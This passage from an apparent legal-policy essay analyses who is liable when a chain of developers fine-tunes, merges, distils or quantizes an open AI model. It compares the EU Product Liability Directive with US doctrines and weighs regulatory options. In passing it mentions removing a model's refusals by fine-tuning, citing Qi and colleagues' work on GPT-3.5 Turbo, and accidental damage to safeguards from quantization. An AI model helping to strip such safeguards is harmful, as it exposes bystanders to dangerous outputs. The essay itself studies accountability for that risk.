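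The condition about foresight is more troublesome. Suppose A warned in its risk assessment that people would remove the refusals. E could argue that the change was not substantial because A foresaw it. A's careful assessment would then help E escape liability, and E would lose that argument if A had never considered the danger. It makes more sense to read "foreseen" as covering only changes that the manufacturer assessed and accepted, such as those in a plan for future updates. The recitals give this reading some support, since they describe any modification that changes a product's risk profile as substantial, without mentioning foresight.

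A company is also liable as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its own name or trademark on a product. A business that quantizes someone else's model and sells it under its own brand could therefore be liable for the whole model, even if quantization changed nothing important.

### How the first manufacturer escapes

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. Developer A could use this defense if E removed the refusals. But the defense is not available if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control.

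Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. An open license normally gives everyone permission to modify the model, so on a literal reading A has consented to whatever B and E do. A would then remain liable for the defects they introduce, and E would not become a manufacturer by modifying the model, because E's change was within A's control.

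Courts may well reject this reading. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to someone connecting another component to its product merely by making this possible or failing to prohibit it. But that passage is about components, and a license that expressly permits modification does more than fail to prohibit it. Until a court decides, a developer has some reason to write a license that forbids the removal of safeguards.

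A manufacturer also keeps control as long as it can supply updates. This clearly covers a model that runs on A's own servers. If A has published the weights, it can release a safer version but cannot install it on other people's computers. According to the recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update when supplying or installing it is beyond its control.

Both original manufacturers and modifiers can argue in their defense that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible, whether or not the defendant had it. This defense might have protected a company whose fine-tuning caused emergent misalignment in 2024, but it would be much harder to use now. Member states can restrict it, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

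A modifier's one further defense is to prove that the defect is in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defense is easy to apply when a mechanic replaces a car's brakes and the steering fails. But fine-tuning and quantization change almost all of a model's weights, so there may be no unaffected part. A court could instead treat a capability as a part. E could then test the base model and show that it already gave the same dangerous answer.

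### Who pays the victim

When two or more parties are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. The victim can recover the full amount from any one of them. That party can then claim contributions from the others under national law.

Suppose D's model gives dangerous medical advice, E makes the advice worse, and a patient suffers €900,000 of damage. A court thinks D should bear a third of the cost and E two thirds. The patient can still collect the whole €900,000 from D, who can then claim €600,000 from E. If E is bankrupt, D loses that money. If each party had to pay only its own share, E's bankruptcy would leave the patient with €300,000.

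Joint liability therefore protects victims from the problem of many hands, at least when they can find one solvent party. It also gives each developer a reason to choose its business partners carefully. Joint liability is harder to justify if A has never heard of E and had no chance to choose a more reliable partner.

Small software companies can protect themselves from some of these claims. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract not to reclaim compensation from that company, but no contract can limit what either of them owes the victim.

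A criminal's involvement does not reduce what a manufacturer owes if a defect also contributed to the harm. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. So if a defect in E's model contributed to the harm, E owes the same amount even if the user meant to hurt someone.

The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove a defect. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant records, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. It can make a similar presumption when a defect is likely but too technically complex for the victim to prove. A victim doesn't have to explain how a model works inside. These rules may establish that E's version was defective, but not whether the defect came from B's data or C's merge.

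If the victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor has a month to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither is liable. This gives commercial distributors a good reason to keep records of where their models came from, which people who pass models along often neglect to do.

### The open-source exclusion

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, putting software in an open repository does not by itself make it commercial, but charging for it does. So does supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

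A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service may be liable, because a free product can still be commercial. The open-source exclusion describes open-source licenses as ones that let anyone run, copy, change and redistribute the software. A license that forbids dangerous uses may not meet that description, so a developer that adds such terms for safety could lose the exclusion that a less cautious developer keeps.

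If a business builds a volunteer's free model into its product, the business is liable for the model's defects and the volunteer is not. This division is sensible because the business chose the model and can test and insure the product. But if a volunteer distributes an unlocked model directly to users, a victim would have to find the volunteer, who may use a pseudonym, and prove negligence under national law. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover damages from anyone, but they don't have to.

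A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made such negligence claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility among AI developers. The groups that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about whether to revive the rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

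### Three American doctrines

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts are still deciding whether it covers AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot to proceed, as long as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. If courts treat models as products, three older doctrines will help determine which developers are liable.

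The **substantial alteration** defense protects a manufacturer when someone else changes its product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine to speed up production, and a worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a change that destroyed a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". This resembles the case in which E removes A's refusals. Courts in some other states give manufacturers less protection and ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the change.

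The New York court later limited this protection in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a teenage supermarket employee lost a hand in a meat grinder after the supermarket had removed its guard. The court held that a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn about the dangers of removing a guard. A warning from A would not stop E from deliberately removing the model's refusals, but it might help a modifier who doesn't know that a certain quantization format can damage those refusals.

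**The component parts doctrine** protects suppliers whose parts were not defective in themselves. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), a company built a tank to another firm's specifications for use in a coffee plant, and a worker was hurt because nobody had fitted the necessary safety devices. New Jersey's highest court ruled for the tank's builder. But a supplier can be liable if its part is defective or if it takes a substantial role in designing the finished product. Merely publishing weights would not give A that role, but sending engineers to help a customer adapt the model might.

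**Superseding cause** is the legal counterpart of Hart and Honoré's idea that a later act can relieve an earlier party of responsibility. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a poorly protected roadworks site, injuring a worker. The contractor blamed the driver. New York's highest court held that a later act does not break the causal link if it is a foreseeable consequence of the situation the defendant created. A careless driver entering the site was exactly the danger a proper barrier would have prevented.

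The same court decided *Robinson* and *Derdiarian* in the same year, but foreseeability mattered only in *Derdiarian*, because the contractor there had already been negligent, while the manufacturer in *Robinson* had sold a safe machine. A's liability therefore depends on whether A did anything wrong before E became involved. If A carelessly released a model with dangerous knowledge, the foreseeability of E's act counts against A. If the release was reasonably safe, foreseeability alone may not be enough to make A liable.

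Congress could replace part of this patchwork. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. A company that deploys an AI system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

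### The chain under both systems

Suppose A's training gives the model dangerous knowledge, every version up to D's refuses to share it, and E removes the refusals. Suppose also that all five are businesses, that they release their models after December 8, 2026, and that a user of E's version injures a bystander.

| Party | EU directive | American law, following New York's cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | Probably not liable, unless the base model was already defective | Probably not liable for the design, but possibly for a careless release |
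| B and C | Probably not liable, since their versions still refused | Probably not liable |
| D | Probably not liable, since the defect arose later | Probably not liable for the design |
| E | Liable | Probably liable, unless the user's crime counts as a superseding cause |

Although the directive allows joint liability, E would probably be the only developer who has to pay. Joint liability applies only to parties who are each liable in their own right, and A to D can all argue that the defect appeared after they released their versions. A can also argue that its model is not a component of E's, because D's student model contains none of A's weights.

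The victim's best claim against A is that the base model was already defective, because anyone could unlock its dangerous knowledge with a few examples. A could reply that other open models' safeguards are just as easy to defeat, so nobody is entitled to expect better. But weak safeguards across an industry don't show that the public has agreed to accept the risk. The result might depend on whether A tested for the knowledge and whether A could have kept it out of the training data at a reasonable cost.

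EU and American law differ more when nobody intended harm. If C merges B's and F's models, which each refuse to give dangerous help, and the merged model gives it, the EU directive probably makes C liable even if C was not at fault. B and F are probably not liable, since neither of their models was defective on its own. American courts often ask whether there was a reasonable alternative design, so C might avoid liability there if no other merging method would have been safer and ordinary tests would not have revealed the danger. The same difference applies to E if it quantizes D's model and accidentally damages its refusals.

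C and E are the first people who could have tested their versions, which is a reason to hold them strictly liable even when they are not at fault. If they can't afford either testing or insurance, they can choose not to supply the model commercially. The case is harder when the base model was defective from the start. If a company builds a health app on A's model and both the app and the model give dangerous advice, the directive keeps responsibility shared, and the company and A can each be liable for the full amount.

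### Three ways to regulate modification risks

Compensation comes too late to prevent a severe harm, and even a large company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues therefore compare three options for what regulators could require in advance.

| Option | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers directly | Test modified models for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents | Reaches the party that made the change | Could burden a large and varied group |
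| Regulate original developers | Add safeguards and restrict certain modifications | Concentrates on a few well-resourced companies | Cannot prevent every dangerous change, and may make developers too restrictive |
| Rely on tort law and guidance | Clarify how negligence law applies to modifiers and publish best practices | Keeps regulation narrow | May not reduce the risk enough |

They recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers. If governments regulate original developers, the rules should also require those developers to reduce the risks from later modifications. Governments should then monitor modifiers and be ready to impose targeted duties on them if they can still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

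This order is reasonable for ordinary risks because it begins with the parties that are easiest to find. But regulators may not learn that modifiers can create an unacceptable risk until one of them has done so. The original developer can then withdraw access to a closed model, but if the weights are open, a new duty on modifiers will not affect people who ignore the law, so the original developer's precautions have to work before release.

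The three options also interact. A legal duty to test can define what counts as reasonable care in a negligence case. Under the EU directive, a court must presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Guidance can have a similar but weaker effect, because a developer that ignores published advice will find it harder to show that it was careful.

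### Duties before release and control afterward

The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers of systemic-risk models to plan for modification. They must consider how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards, and choose safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. They must also account for how they will release the model, so a safeguard that is good enough for a model on the company's own servers may be inadequate for one that anyone can download.

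This only requires a developer to consider common kinds of change, such as fine-tuning that removes refusals. The developer does not have to predict that E will unlock a distilled copy of C's merge. But the Code would not apply to A in the example, because A's model is not a systemic-risk model.

A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service can do much more than the publisher of an open model. It can screen a customer's data, test the customized model, monitor its use and shut it down. Qi and colleagues weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so OpenAI was able to inspect both the training data and the resulting model.

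Under the directive, such a change is within the original developer's control, unlike one that E makes at home. The developer performs or at least authorizes the modification by running the customer's training job, so it can't avoid liability by saying that the defect arose later. The customer doesn't become a manufacturer just by ordering the change, but it can become one by selling the customized model under its own name. The victim could then claim from either the customer or the original developer.

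These rules put responsibility on the party that can act, but they also give developers an incentive to give up control. A company that keeps its weights and monitors its customers remains liable, while one that publishes the same weights may escape liability for what happens next. Giving up control should not end a developer's responsibility, which should depend on its decision to publish as well as on what it can do afterward.

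### The case against lasting responsibility

Developers of open models object that they cannot supervise the people who download their models. Once A's weights are on someone else's computer, A can't recall them, see how they are used or stop that person from modifying them. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that many proposals wrongly assume one company develops a product, distributes it and controls what happens next. Slater wants legal duties to reflect what each party actually knows and controls.

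Developers also fear that lasting responsibility would discourage publication. During the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that the bill would hold original developers liable for misuse they could not predict. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed a letter supporting open-weight models. According to Slater, the signatories argued that these models widen access, strengthen competition and contribute to security, and asked for targeted measures against real risks instead of sweeping restrictions. Some people are considering much stronger measures than liability, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether governments could enforce a ban on open weights.

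Recent state laws on age checks show how legislators can adapt a rule to open development. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, requires operating system providers to collect a user's age or birth date and pass an age range to apps. Volunteers who maintain free operating systems may have no user accounts and no way to collect or share this information. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code to a larger product.

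California's legislators responded with a bill that limits the rules to complete consumer products and excludes components. It also exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a license that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

The exemption makes sense for age checks, which a volunteer project may have no practical way to carry out, but it is a poor precedent for rules on dangerous capabilities. A developer can test a model before release whether or not it will manage user accounts afterward, and testing matters more when others are allowed to modify the model. The treatment of components is a more useful precedent, because someone who contributes a harmless dataset should not have to assess every model that uses it.

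### Foreseeability and the cheapest way to prevent harm

One reply to open developers is that even if A cannot identify E, it can expect somebody to remove the refusals soon after release. This is a good reason for A to consider the danger in advance, but it cannot establish liability by itself, since the maker of a kitchen knife also knows that someone will eventually misuse one. A can be liable only if there is something it should have done differently.

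Slater's emphasis on actual knowledge would reward A for not testing. A better rule would cover what A would have learned from reasonable tests before release.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. To apply this to a chain of models, suppose each modified version has a 2 percent chance of leading to $100 million of harm. A modifier can reduce that chance to 1 percent by spending $50,000 on tests. The original developer can reduce it to 0.5 percent for every version by spending $1 million before release. If both take precautions, the chance is 0.2 percent.

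| Who takes precautions | Total expected cost, one version | Total expected cost, 100 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2 million | $200 million |
| Modifiers only | $1.05 million | $105 million |
| A only | $1.5 million | $51 million |
| A and the modifiers | $1.25 million | $26 million |

With one modified version, leaving the precautions to the modifier costs least. With 100, A's precautions are well worth their cost because A pays for them only once. Having the modifiers test their versions is still worthwhile, so making A solely responsible would give up an inexpensive way to reduce the harm.

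The easiest precaution also depends on the danger. E can simply choose not to remove refusals deliberately, whereas A may be able to prevent their removal only by keeping the weights private. For accidental damage from quantization, the easiest precaution is probably for A to test the popular formats once.

The same example helps explain the fear that liability would discourage developers from publishing models. Suppose A would earn $5 million from releasing the weights, and other people would gain $60 million. After subtracting the $26 million cost with full precautions, the release would leave society $39 million better off. But if A had to pay for all the remaining harm, its costs would be $21 million, more than the $5 million it would earn. A would keep the model private, and other people would lose the $60 million gain.

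If A only had to take the $1 million of precautions, it would publish. This supports giving original developers a duty of care rather than making them liable for everything that later goes wrong. But if other people gained only $10 million, the release would do more harm than good, and the law should not encourage it.

A duty of care also leaves $20 million of expected harm for someone to bear. Modifiers might pay for some of it, but many would be too poor or too hard to find. It could help to require commercial modifiers to carry insurance, or to set up a compensation fund that large developers pay into. A fund would compensate victims without a long argument over whose training caused the harm, but if every developer paid the same amount, careful developers would subsidize careless ones.

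The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, offers a compromise between full responsibility and complete exemption. Slater notes that it largely excludes noncommercial open-source software but creates lighter duties for certain organizations that support it, known as open-source software stewards. A similar rule for AI could require whoever publishes a powerful base model to test it, warn modifiers about known weaknesses and provide a way to report new ones. The publisher would not have to control what people do with the weights.
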